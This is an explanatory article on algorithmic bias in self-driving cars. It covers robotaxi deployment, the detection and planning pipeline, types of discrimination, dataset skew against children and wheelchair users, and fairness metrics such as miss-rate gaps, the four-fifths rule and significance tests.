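# Algorithmic bias in autonomous vehicles

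## What would it mean for a self-driving car to discriminate?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions such as a mapped part of a city. Engineers train large parts of this software on examples, such as camera images in which human annotators have outlined every pedestrian, and recordings of people driving. Algorithmic bias in AVs means that the software works less well for some groups of people than for others, or treats them worse, with the groups defined by traits such as age, sex, skin tone or disability. A detector might overlook children more often than adults. A driving model might stop less readily for some pedestrians because the drivers it learned from did. Most of the people at risk are outside the car and cannot choose whose software they encounter.

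### Where driverless cars run

In late 2026 this concerns a great many people in the United States and China, and far fewer in Europe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driverless service in 14 US cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). At the end of October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five of its markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to ride counts collected by the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. An empty car encounters as many pedestrians as a full one, so ride counts are a poor measure of how many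 people the software has to detect.

Several Chinese cities also have fully driverless passenger services, but Europe had none by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). London comes closest to having one. Uber and the British company Wayve have carried paying passengers there since 3 September, but a licensed driver sits at the wheel, must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year. A separate permit scheme has allowed trials without a driver since 15 May, but in early September no operator in London had completed its first stage. Waymo and the Chinese technology company Baidu are preparing commercial services in the city, according to the Associated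 Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Baidu's test cars carry safety operators, and Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* gives 2027 as its target for public riders. In October, the Committee wrote that companies were hoping to launch driverless services before the end of the year, but Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, had already reported in September that this would not happen.

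### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead of an AV travelling at 50 km/h. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019), a review of the technical and ethical literature, divides the software that responds to her into perception, decision-making and control.

A self-driving car's cameras record a pedestrian as a patch of pixels, and many cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A model called a pedestrian detector then marks where people are in the sensor data by drawing a rectangle around each one and giving it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software keeps the rectangles that score above a threshold and discards the rest. It then uses each person's position in successive images to forecast where they will be over the next few seconds. Everything after detection depends on the rectangle,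 so a system built this way makes no forecast for a person without one.

Lim and Taeihagh divide decision-making into mission planning, which picks the route; behavioural planning, which picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change; and motion planning, which works out the steps to carry it out. At the crossing, behavioural planning determines whether the car yields. A common method is to generate many candidate paths and score each one for collision risk, delay and discomfort, using weights that engineers set or the system learns in training. Control algorithms then turn the chosen path into steering angle and brake pressure.

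Timing matters as much as the final result. If half a second passes before the brakes engage, the car travels about 7 metres at full speed. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 14 metres to stop, which leaves it about 4 metres short of the woman. If a full second passes, it hits her at roughly 22 km/h.

In the older, modular design, separate programs carry out these steps, and each passes on its result, such as a list of rectangles, a set of forecasts or a chosen path. After a near miss, an engineer can go through the log and find the step that failed. Newer designs give several or all of the steps to one learned model that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Developers call this end-to-end driving, and Wayve (2026) describes its own technology as "based on end-to-end AI". Developers often train such a model to copy recorded human driving, a method called imitation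 learning. Some researchers instead use a vision-language model (VLM) to interpret the street scene and propose a manoeuvre. A VLM is a general-purpose model that takes in images and text and produces text.

The newer designs can handle situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they are harder to inspect. An end-to-end model need not produce a list of pedestrians, though some developers add one as a check. As Lim and Taeihagh pointed out in 2019, no programmer specifies the logic of a machine-learning system, and people cannot easily work it out from the trained model.

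### What counts as a miss

The basic measure of a detector is its miss rate, the share of people present whom it fails to find. If 1,000 people appear in a set of images and the detector finds 900, the miss rate is 10%. If it misses 10% of adults and 15% of children, the miss-rate gap is 5 percentage points, and a child in those images is one and a half times as likely as an adult to go undetected.

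"Finding" someone needs a definition too, because a predicted rectangle almost never matches the annotator's rectangle exactly. Researchers usually compute the overlap between the two:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

A detection counts as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap by more than 50%. If an adult's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left shares 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels that the two boxes cover together. The overlap is 60%, so the adult counts as detected. At 15 pixels off, the overlap falls to 45% and the adult counts as missed, even though a car would probably brake the same way in both cases.

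The rule penalizes errors on small figures more heavily. For a child whose box measures 20 by 50 pixels, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of 33%, which counts as a miss. Part of a measured gap between children and adults can therefore come from the scoring rule, even though the detector registered that something was there.

### Bias that does no harm

Statistical bias is a systematic departure from a statistical standard, such as the true make-up of a population, and the term does not imply blame. Lim and Taeihagh give the example of a car trained on data from a single country, which may learn local driving patterns that do not hold elsewhere. This is a defect if the manufacturer exports the car, but it may not matter if the car is only used in that country.

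Engineers sometimes want statistical bias. Imagine 100 pedestrians passing a camera. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, the detector finds 90 of them and raises 5 false alarms. With the threshold at 0.2, it finds 97 and raises 40. The lower setting reports 137 people where there were 100, which is a terrible estimate of the crowd, and an engineer may well prefer it, since braking for a shadow usually costs less than failing to brake for a person. (Only up to a point. A car that brakes hard for too many shadows invites the driver behind to run into it.)

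Developers can also skew training data deliberately. Wheelchair users make up a small share of the people on most streets, so a representative sample gives a detector few examples of them to learn from. A developer who includes them at ten times their true share creates a statistically biased dataset in order to treat them more equally.

Not every difference between groups points to a fault. In the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic discrimination*, Berendt (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that classifies women as shorter than men. It reveals a biological regularity, and Berendt does not count it as biased. A similar case in traffic would be a model that predicts an 80-year-old man will walk more slowly than a younger one. If the prediction is accurate and the car waits for him, he benefits.

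### When a difference is wrongful

Berendt separates two meanings of "discriminate". In the epistemic sense, it means telling cases apart, which every classifier does. A pedestrian detector, for example, discriminates between people and lamp posts. For the moral and legal sense, in which discrimination is wrong, Berendt cites a 1996 definition by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Under it, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

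For a car, the undesirable outcome is a higher risk of injury or, more mildly, a longer wait at the kerb. The grounds are more difficult. Hardly anyone would defend a gap by skin tone by saying that darker-skinned people deserve less protection. Children are a harder case, because they are small and fill fewer pixels, so some of the gap follows from optics. Berendt raises a similar question about pay, asking whether it is fair for women in a firm to earn less if they are on average less highly skilled. Berendt suggests that some decades ago most people would probably have accepted this, whereas many would now add that the schooling behind those skills, and the value placed on different kinds of work, are themselves unfair. A similar argument can be made about cars. Optics explains why a given camera picks up a distant child poorly, but not why the manufacturer chose that camera or why the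 car was going that fast.

Berendt also locates bias in how people use an algorithm, not in the algorithm itself. A detector that overlooks children gives a shopping centre bad visitor statistics, but it endangers children if it controls a car's brakes. Similarly, if drivers in some city stop less often for one ethnic group, a model that describes this accurately has no statistical bias. It might be useful to a sociologist, but it becomes a problem when a company uses it to drive cars.

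Lawyers and ethicists classify discrimination by how it comes about. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion. A planner that kept a smaller safety distance from men than from women would be a clear example. The American term is disparate treatment, which Lim and Taeihagh say covers both discriminatory intent and formally applying different rules to different groups.

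Indirect discrimination arises when a rule applies to everybody but puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Berendt considers the related American legal concept of disparate impact close enough for analysing algorithms. Suppose an AV's software discards every detection below 1.3 metres in height so that the car does not brake for litter bins. The rule does not mention age or disability, but it discards small children and many wheelchair users. Height is a proxy here, meaning a feature that correlates with a personal characteristic without being one. (Berendt's example is a ZIP code that stands in for being Black.) The effect can be indirect discrimination even if no one intended it. Whether the disadvantage is unjustified depends on how many needless stops the rule prevents, and on whether a better filter could prevent them without discarding these people.

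Structural discrimination is disadvantage to a group that arises from how a whole system works rather than from any single discriminatory choice. For example, one firm might record its training data in the districts where its customers live, a supplier might tune the detector on those recordings, and a test centre might check the result with a dummy the size of an average man. Each decision is defensible on its own, but the car still works less well for people in the other districts. Lim and Taeihagh worry about a version of this in which many cars with the same preferences repeatedly expose the same groups to extra risk.

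These ideas can conflict. A car that estimated pedestrians' ages and gave older people more time would apply different rules to different groups. Berendt describes a choice in American thinking between anticlassification, which focuses on fair procedure and is wary of sorting people by group, and antisubordination, which aims at substantive equality. Estimating age goes against anticlassification but serves antisubordination. The car could avoid this conflict by responding to measured walking speed instead, which would help slow walkers of any age. Skin tone has no such substitute, because a developer has to record it somewhere, at least in testing, to find out whether a detector misses darker-skinned people more often.

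### Three ways a car could treat people unequally

A self-driving car's perception system can detect some groups of people less reliably than others. The miss-rate gap measures this as the difference between groups in the share of people the system fails to detect. If this is discrimination at all, it will usually look like indirect discrimination, because the car applies the same detector and threshold to everyone.

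A car can also detect everyone equally well and still behave differently towards them. The yield rate measures this as the share of crossing situations in which a driver or model decides to stop for the pedestrian. The obvious way such differences could arise is for a model trained on human drivers to pick up their habits. Berendt recalls a similar case at a London medical school, where a screening program based on the school's past admissions decisions systematically discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. Whether a driving model's behaviour amounted to direct or indirect discrimination would depend partly on whether it responded to the characteristic itself or to a proxy such as clothing.

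Finally, designers could deliberately program cars to protect some people more than others. Lim and Taeihagh discuss cars that give priority to children, and cars that minimise total harm and so steer risk towards a motorcyclist with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. They also describe a manufacturer that makes its cars more careful in affluent districts because damages there are higher. In these cases the software works as intended, so the objection is to what it was designed to do.

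Failures in detection, forecasting and planning may be hard to tell apart from outside the car, since each can end with the car not stopping for a pedestrian. In a modular system, investigators can check the log. If it contains no bounding box for the pedestrian, the detector failed; otherwise, they can examine the forecast and the planner's weights. An end-to-end model may leave no such record, so investigators would have to test it on matched scenes that differ only in the person crossing and compare what the car does. Even a clear difference would not show whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and did not stop.

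## How do skewed data get into the driving system?

A detector can work badly for some people even if its training images match the street exactly. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) lists five sources of bias, and training data is only one of them. Danks and London use "bias" to mean a departure from a statistical, moral or legal standard, so a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

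### Five sources of bias

Their example of training data bias is a smaller version of the single-country case. A car's makers intend it for the whole United States but train it only in Pittsburgh, where it learns local driving customs. Outsiders will have trouble spotting the problem because developers often keep their training data private.

A system can also be biased by the information it uses, a problem Danks and London call algorithmic focus. Lim and Taeihagh give the example of a car's planner that takes a person's age or gender as an input. The law may rule out such an input even where it improves predictions. The developer then has to accept one bias or the other, because using the information breaks the legal standard and ignoring it makes the predictions less accurate. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020), 20 people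 from academia, industry and government met in York in November 2019 to discuss how far cars should detect legally protected characteristics and act on them.

Processing bias comes from the calculation itself. For example, a tracker might average a pedestrian's last few positions to remove camera jitter. This improves forecasts for people who walk steadily but delays them for people who change direction abruptly. Danks and London think that many, perhaps most, such biases are deliberate, because engineers accept them to offset another problem, such as noisy data.

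Transfer bias arises when someone uses a system outside the setting it was made for. A car built for American roads would drive badly in the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps left. Danks and London would call the same failure training data bias if the developer had intended the car for the whole world, so the label depends on the car's intended use. A less obvious case would be a detector developed in a hilly city with a young population and then sold to a flat seaside town where many residents use mobility scooters.

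Finally, a person or another program can misread an algorithm's output, which Danks and London call interpretation bias. A confidence score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance that someone is there. Suppose a detector gives wheelchair users lower scores than equally visible people on foot. A planner that treats the scores as probabilities may then brake later for wheelchair users, even though the detector found them.

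### From the street to the dataset

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted how often different groups of people appear in four widely used sets of street images. They used the images to test eight ready-made detectors, so the counts do not describe the data those detectors were trained on. The counts do show what kinds of people a car's camera tends to record.

| Test set | Where and when | Adults | Children | Children's share |
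|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Germany, day | 4,568 | 233 | 4.9% |
| EuroCity-Day | Seven European cities, day | 4,498 | 100 | 2.2% |
| EuroCity-Night | Seven European cities, night | 4,165 | 68 | 1.6% |
| BDD100k | United States, day and night | 6,293 | 190 | 2.9% |
| All four | | 19,524 | 591 | 2.9% |

Driving datasets only include people the camera car passes. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in the three European sets because they found so few darker-skinned people in them. They cite an estimate that darker-skinned people make up around 1% of Germany's population. In BDD100k, the American set, they labelled 2,724 people as lighter-skinned and 789 (22%) as darker-skinned. A detector trained only on the European recordings would have very few examples of darker-skinned people to learn from.

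Weather and time of day also skew the data. Among the images that contained labelled pedestrians, Li and colleagues counted 4,409 from the daytime and 1,524 from the night. Only 277 showed rain, compared with 3,800 that did not, and fog and snow were too rare to analyse. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that wheelchair users often have to travel in the road after a snowstorm, because cities clear the streets before the pavements. They also have to use the road where a pavement is damaged or has no dropped kerb. If no images are collected in snow, the detector never trains on wheelchair users in snowy traffic lanes.

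Annotators then outline the people in the images. If they overlook someone, the training process treats that person as background and penalises the model for finding them. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes the disability scholar Karen Nakamura, who notes that drivers who hit wheelchair users often say they never saw them. She suspects that annotators may fail to recognise wheelchair users too.

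Annotators also have to sort what they see into categories, and some people do not fit neatly. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Whittaker and colleagues recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". They ask whether the software would have had similar trouble with someone in a wheelchair or on a scooter. The crash shows that a system can detect an object in good time and still fail to treat it as a person, but it leaves their question open.

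To compare groups, someone must also label people's personal characteristics. Two annotators working for Li and colleagues independently judged from appearance whether each person was a child or an adult, and male or female, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. Their agreement was high, between 0.80 and 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa measures only consistency, so it would be just as high if both annotators mistook every tall 14-year-old for an adult. The annotators labelled age for 20,115 people but gender for only 16,070. They did not label disability, so the counts don't show how many wheelchair users the four datasets contain.

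### The people who drop out

Li and colleagues kept only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking them from view. Researchers call this common rule the "reasonable subset". The rule is sensible because nobody can reliably judge age or gender from a blurry 20-pixel figure, but it does not affect everyone equally.

If a camera shows a one-metre-tall object at ten metres as 100 pixels high, an adult of 1.75 metres stays above the 50-pixel limit out to 35 metres, but a child of 1.1 metres only out to 22. At 25 metres, where the woman in the earlier example stepped off the kerb, the adult measures 70 pixels and the child 44, so only the adult is counted. Parked cars also hide more of a child than of an adult, so the rule about obstructions probably excludes more children. This may be one reason why the table contains so few of them. If a developer also applies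 the 50-pixel limit to training images, the detector will not be trained on that child.

Data cleaning can remove people's data because it is unusual. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes how analysts discard outlying data as noise so that the dominant patterns stand out. She argues that people with disabilities differ from the norm by definition, and that analysts are most likely to discard the data of those who differ most.

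### What the average hides

Training adjusts a model until its average error over all the examples is as small as possible. To see what this does to a small group, imagine 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 300, or 3%, use wheelchairs, and count only the misses. The overall miss rate is

$$m = 0.97\,m_{\text{walkers}} + 0.03\,m_{\text{wheelchair users}}$$

One percentage point on the walkers' miss rate therefore weighs as much as 32 points on the wheelchair users'. Suppose training could end with either of two models:

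| | Walkers missed (of 9,700) | Wheelchair users missed (of 300) | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 485 (5%) | 120 (40%) | 605 (6.05%) |
| Model B | 582 (6%) | 30 (10%) | 612 (6.12%) |

Model A has seven fewer misses in 10,000 than the other model, although it misses four times as many wheelchair users. Even if it missed all 300 of them, its overall miss rate would rise only to 7.85%. This can happen even with data that aren't skewed. If 3% of the people on the street use wheelchairs, the sample in the example is representative.

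Real training minimises a smoother quantity than a count of misses, and a large enough model may serve both groups well without doing worse on one to do better on the other. Still, developers often add regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting unusual examples too closely. Danks and London give it as an example of processing bias. Regularisation stops the model from memorising noise, but the algorithm can treat a rare kind of pedestrian as noise too.

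The confidence threshold, which engineers usually set at the end, can put the small group at a further disadvantage because its misses add little to the total number of errors. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts model A's misses from 485 to 194 among walkers and from 120 to 45 among wheelchair users, but raises false alarms from 200 to 600. An engineer who adds up the errors gets 805 at the old setting and 839 at the new one, and keeps the old setting. If half of the 10,000 pedestrians used wheelchairs, the same miss rates and false alarms would give 2,450 errors at the old setting and 1,450 at the new one, and the engineer would lower the threshold.

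### Too few examples or too few pixels?

Children are both scarce in the data and small, and these problems call for different remedies. More pictures of children may help a detector trained on too few, but they add no detail to a blurred figure 44 pixels tall. For that, the developer might need a sharper camera or a slower car. Children's small size also makes them scarcer in the data, because the 50-pixel rule discards small figures.

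Li and colleagues suspect that size explains much of the detection gap they found between children and adults. They compared the bounding boxes around children with those around pedestrians the detectors missed. Both tended to be small, and none was more than 400 pixels tall or 200 wide. This fits their suspicion, but it does not rule out a shortage of children in the training data, since a detector trained on too few children would also miss people with small boxes.

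Two other experiments could separate the causes. A researcher could compare children and adults whose boxes have the same height in pixels. If detectors still missed the children more often, size could not be the whole explanation. A researcher could also train the same model twice, once on data with few children and once on data with many, and test both versions on the same images. Any difference would come from the training data. Li and colleagues could not do the second experiment because the detectors they used came already trained.

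In their results, the age gap was already large by day, so poor light cannot be its main cause. Night images carry less information for any detector, but the effect varied widely between detectors. YOLOX, a general-purpose detector, missed 9.7% of men by day and 10.0% at night, while CSP, a specialised pedestrian detector, missed 26.8% by day and 61.6% at night. Both processed the same images, so the difference between them must come from how their makers designed or trained them. Because the two detectors differ in both respects, this comparison does not show which was responsible.

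The make-up of a test set is little help in judging whether scarce training data caused a detector's errors. In EuroCity-Night, the annotators labelled slightly more women than men, 1,318 against 1,265, yet most of the detectors missed women more often. Scarcity could still be the cause, because the test set contains no information about how many women at night appeared in the detectors' training data.

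Moura cites an analysis in which standard models were less precise for darker-skinned pedestrians even where neither obstructions nor the time of day made detection hard. This rules out those two explanations but leaves others, such as low contrast between a person and the background or too few darker-skinned people in the training data. Moura attributes such failures to developers' decisions and denies that some people are simply harder to identify. That claim is too strong for a distant child, who appears smaller and is therefore harder to detect. It is more plausible for wheelchair users, who are often as easy to see as anyone else, but there is less evidence about them. Ibrahimi, Masso and Kesselring (2026) note in *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* that people with reduced mobility are still underrepresented in empirical research on AVs.

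### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

In a 2017 article, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, predicted that machines were unlikely to interpret the movements of her friend Adam any better than people do. Adam has cerebral palsy and travels backwards in his wheelchair, pushing it with his feet and craning his neck to see where he is going. He is faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. At intersections, well-meaning strangers sometimes turn his chair round and push him back onto the pavement.

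The article contains no test of this prediction. AFB, the American Foundation for the Blind, cites a 2018 publication by Treviranus for an experiment in which a simulated AV consistently hit a person moving backwards in a wheelchair. In Moura's more detailed account, Treviranus showed a model images of her friend, and it failed to recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should drive on through the intersection. When Treviranus raised the problem, she was told that the model would improve once it had been trained on more images of people using wheelchairs.

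According to 1cademy's short study note *Disability as an AI Outlier*, later models trained to recognise people in wheelchairs ran the friend over with "greater confidence" because they assumed that wheelchair users always move forwards. The evidence for this is thin. Neither the note nor Moura's brief names the models or gives any confidence values, and the explanation may be a guess. If it is right, the extra data fixed the early model's failure to detect a person but exposed a fault in the next step, forecasting which way that person would move.

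A simple calculation shows how this could happen without any error in the data. Suppose a forecaster has watched $n$ wheelchair users, $k$ of whom moved backwards. An old rule of thumb, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next one will do so as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After 10 people who all moved forwards, the estimate is 1 in 12, or about 8%. After 1,000, it is about 0.1%. A planner might well slow down for an 8% chance that the chair will roll into its path, but at 0.1% it will probably drive on. Neural networks do not use this formula, but consistent examples tend to make them more certain in a similar way. The added confidence is justified for most wheelchair users, but it makes the car more dangerous for Adam.

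Collecting more data of every kind hardly helps either. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair and one wheelchair user in 1,000 moves backwards. A dataset as large as the four test sets combined, with 20,115 people, would contain 0.2 such people on average. Ten times as much data would contain two, and they would still count for only one part in 100,000 of the average error. Someone would have to record people like Adam on purpose and make sure the cleaning step did not discard the recordings.

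Even then, the next person who moves unusually may do so in a different way. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019) write in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that AVs must reliably recognise people who use different kinds of wheelchairs and mobility devices, or who move unusually. These people vary greatly in appearance and movement. Verfassungsblog (2026) quotes a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that current techniques may overlook disabled people as outliers even when the data include them. Whittaker and colleagues doubt that adding a "disability" category to a dataset would solve this. Disabilities vary widely, can come and go within a day, and are often invisible. Such a category could contain a thousand pictures of people rolling forwards in standard wheelchairs and nobody who moves as Adam does.

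## How is unequal detection measured?

Li and colleagues tested eight ready-made detectors on street images. One of them, Faster RCNN, missed 1,023 of 19,524 adults (5.24%) and 154 of 591 children (26.06%). How unequal these results look depends on the measure. Researchers developed most of the common measures for decisions such as lending and hiring, and not all of them apply to pedestrian detection.

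### From job applicants to pedestrians

Fairness researchers usually write $A$ for a person's group, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision. In hiring, $A=0$ might stand for women and $A=1$ for men. $Y=1$ means that an applicant is qualified, and $\hat{Y}=1$ that the firm hires them. The statistical parity difference (SPD) compares the share of each group that gets the good outcome:

$$\text{SPD} = \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0] - \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1]$$

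The equal opportunity difference (EOD) makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

$$\text{EOD} = \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1] - \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1]$$

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, 40 of the women and 60 of the men are qualified, and the firm hires exactly those 100 people. The SPD is −20 percentage points and the EOD is zero.

For a pedestrian detector, $Y=1$ means that a person is there and $\hat{Y}=1$ that the detector finds them. Every box that an annotator has labelled "child" or "adult" contains a person, so the condition $Y=1$ excludes nobody and the two measures coincide. For Faster RCNN, both are

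$$73.94\% - 94.76\% = -20.82 \text{ points}$$

The EOD equals the miss-rate gap with the opposite sign. Some researchers calculate it by subtracting miss rates instead of detection rates, so a positive EOD in one paper can mean the same as a negative one in another.

The average odds difference (AOD) also takes account of false positives:

$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1| + |\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|\big)$$

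The true-positive rate (TPR) is the detection rate. In hiring, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the firm hires anyway, and the firm can count those applicants by sex. In pedestrian detection, a false positive is a box drawn where there is no person. A box around a litter bin has no age, as Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. Nobody can count the correct negatives either, because there is no fixed number of places where the detector could have drawn a box and didn't. Li and colleagues, who dropped the AOD, also had a practical problem because they labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. An apparent false alarm might therefore be a real person outside that subset.

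Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) partly got round this in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* by keeping only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label and assigning all the false alarms in a photograph to that group. Their detector did best on the lightest skin tones in the full set of photographs, but in the filtered set it did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suspect that the mix of people in a scene affects the detector. Filtering may also have changed the settings and crowd sizes in the photographs, so it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth.

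### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) compares groups by the ratio of their selection rates. Under its four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group in employment, but not age, disability or traffic, so applying it to a car's detection of children is only an analogy.

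Faster RCNN's results for age and skin tone come out quite differently under it:

| | Children and adults | Lighter- and darker-skinned people |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates | 26.06% and 5.24% | 5.91% and 3.30% |
| Miss-rate gap | 20.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Ratio of detection rates | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Four-fifths rule | fails | passes |

The detector missed lighter-skinned people 1.8 times as often as darker-skinned people, yet it easily satisfies the rule. Any detector that finds at least 80% of every group will pass, however unequal its miss rates are. If a new version of Faster RCNN missed half as many adults and half as many children, its detection ratio would rise to 0.89 and it would pass on age too, although a child would still be five times as likely as an adult to go undetected.

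The ratio of miss rates can make a very small difference look large. It is 5 for a detector that misses one in 100,000 adults and five in 100,000 children, a difference that hardly anyone would worry about. For pedestrians, the miss-rate ratio and the gap between the miss rates are together more informative than the detection ratio, because the harm comes from the misses.

The confidence threshold can also change how fair a detector appears. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared people standing with their legs straight and together, 39% of their sample, with everyone else. At the lowest threshold, the detector YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of all pedestrians, and the gap between the two groups' miss rates was 4.6 points. At a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.3% and the gap was 15.7 points. These figures and the group sizes imply that the ratio of miss rates fell from about 2.2 to 1.3, while the ratio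 of detection rates fell from 0.95 to 0.71. The higher threshold is therefore less fair by the gap and the four-fifths rule, but fairer by the miss-rate ratio.

Companies may have no settled way of making such choices. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people who worked on AI projects, none involving driving, at a South American software company. They found that fairness testing there was largely ad hoc and that staff had trouble interpreting and applying definitions of fairness.

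The four-fifths rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. Title VII itself remains in force, according to the National Law Review.

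*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* demonstrates that the rule often leads to large errors, both finding an impact where there is none and missing a real one. Suppose a detector finds 40% of adults and, in the long run, 40% of children. In a test with only 20 children, it will find six or fewer a quarter of the time and so fail the rule by chance. The EEOC's text makes an exception for differences based on small numbers. It also allows differences too small to fail the rule to be treated as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant.

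### How much could be chance?

To check whether chance could explain a gap, Li and colleagues used the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap by the amount that such gaps typically vary when two groups have the same true miss rate:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{m(1-m)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two groups' miss rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in them, and $m$ is the miss rate of both groups together. For Faster RCNN's age gap, $m$ is 5.85% and the denominator is 0.98 points, so $z$ is about 21. For skin tone, $z$ is about 2.9. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which requires a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96. Both gaps are significant, including the one that passes the four-fifths rule.

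Significance depends on sample size as well as on the size of the gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had 194,909 pedestrians. If they split them into two equal groups with miss rates near 22%, a gap of 0.4 points would be significant. They therefore also report Cohen's $h$, a measure of effect size that does not grow with the sample:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{m_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{m_2}\right)$$

They highlight values of 0.2 and above for posture, and 0.6 and above for hidden parts of the body. On this scale, Faster RCNN's age gap is 0.61 and its skin-tone gap is 0.13.

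With few people, the danger is the opposite one. The 95% margin of error for a single miss rate is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

For a miss rate of 26% among 591 children, the margin of error is 3.5 points either way. EuroCity-Night has only 68 labelled children, so the same miss rate would have a margin of 10.4 points, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 16% and 36%. Li and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results, but this doesn't reduce the margin of error that comes from having so few children in the dataset.

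Small samples can also make a gap seem to disappear. Li and colleagues found no significant age gap in rain for three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors, and they suggest that rain may slightly reduce bias. But for PRNet, one of the three, the gap was 20.4 percentage points in dry weather and 21.7 in rain. Their miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a sample of just 20 children. The loss of significance is probably due more to the small sample than to any change in how the detectors performed.

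Testing many detectors also increases the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Testing eight detectors for three personal characteristics takes 24 comparisons. Even if every detector worked equally well for all groups, about one comparison would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The formulas also assume that observations are independent, but a camera often records the same person several times. *Occlusion for Free* (2026), which tests a way to recognise when a pedestrian is partly hidden, has 269 detections of heavily hidden people from only 107 individuals, so it calculates its margins of error by resampling people instead of detections. If 591 boxes showed 197 children three times each, and the detector found each child either every time or never, the margin of error would be 6.1 points instead of 3.5.

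### Who decides that someone is a child?

All these calculations take the labels as given. Li and colleagues' annotators judged age and sex from the images, and agreed well by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of people on whom the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions. In BDD100k, the American dataset, about 3% of the labelled people are children, and kappa for age was 0.83. Two annotators who each label 3% of people as children would agree on 94% of people by chance, so a kappa of 0.83 means they agree on 99%. Among 10,000 people, they would agree on 250 children, and each would label 50 more people as children whom the other labels as adults. An arbitrator can settle these cases but has only the same image to judge from.

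Labelling errors can narrow or widen the measured gap between children and adults. Suppose a detector misses 26% of the 600 children in a test set and 5% of the 19,400 adults. If annotators mislabel a random 1% of the adults as children, the group labelled as children gains 194 adults, and its measured miss rate drops to about 21%. If they mainly mislabel small, distant adults, whom detectors often miss, the gap could widen instead.

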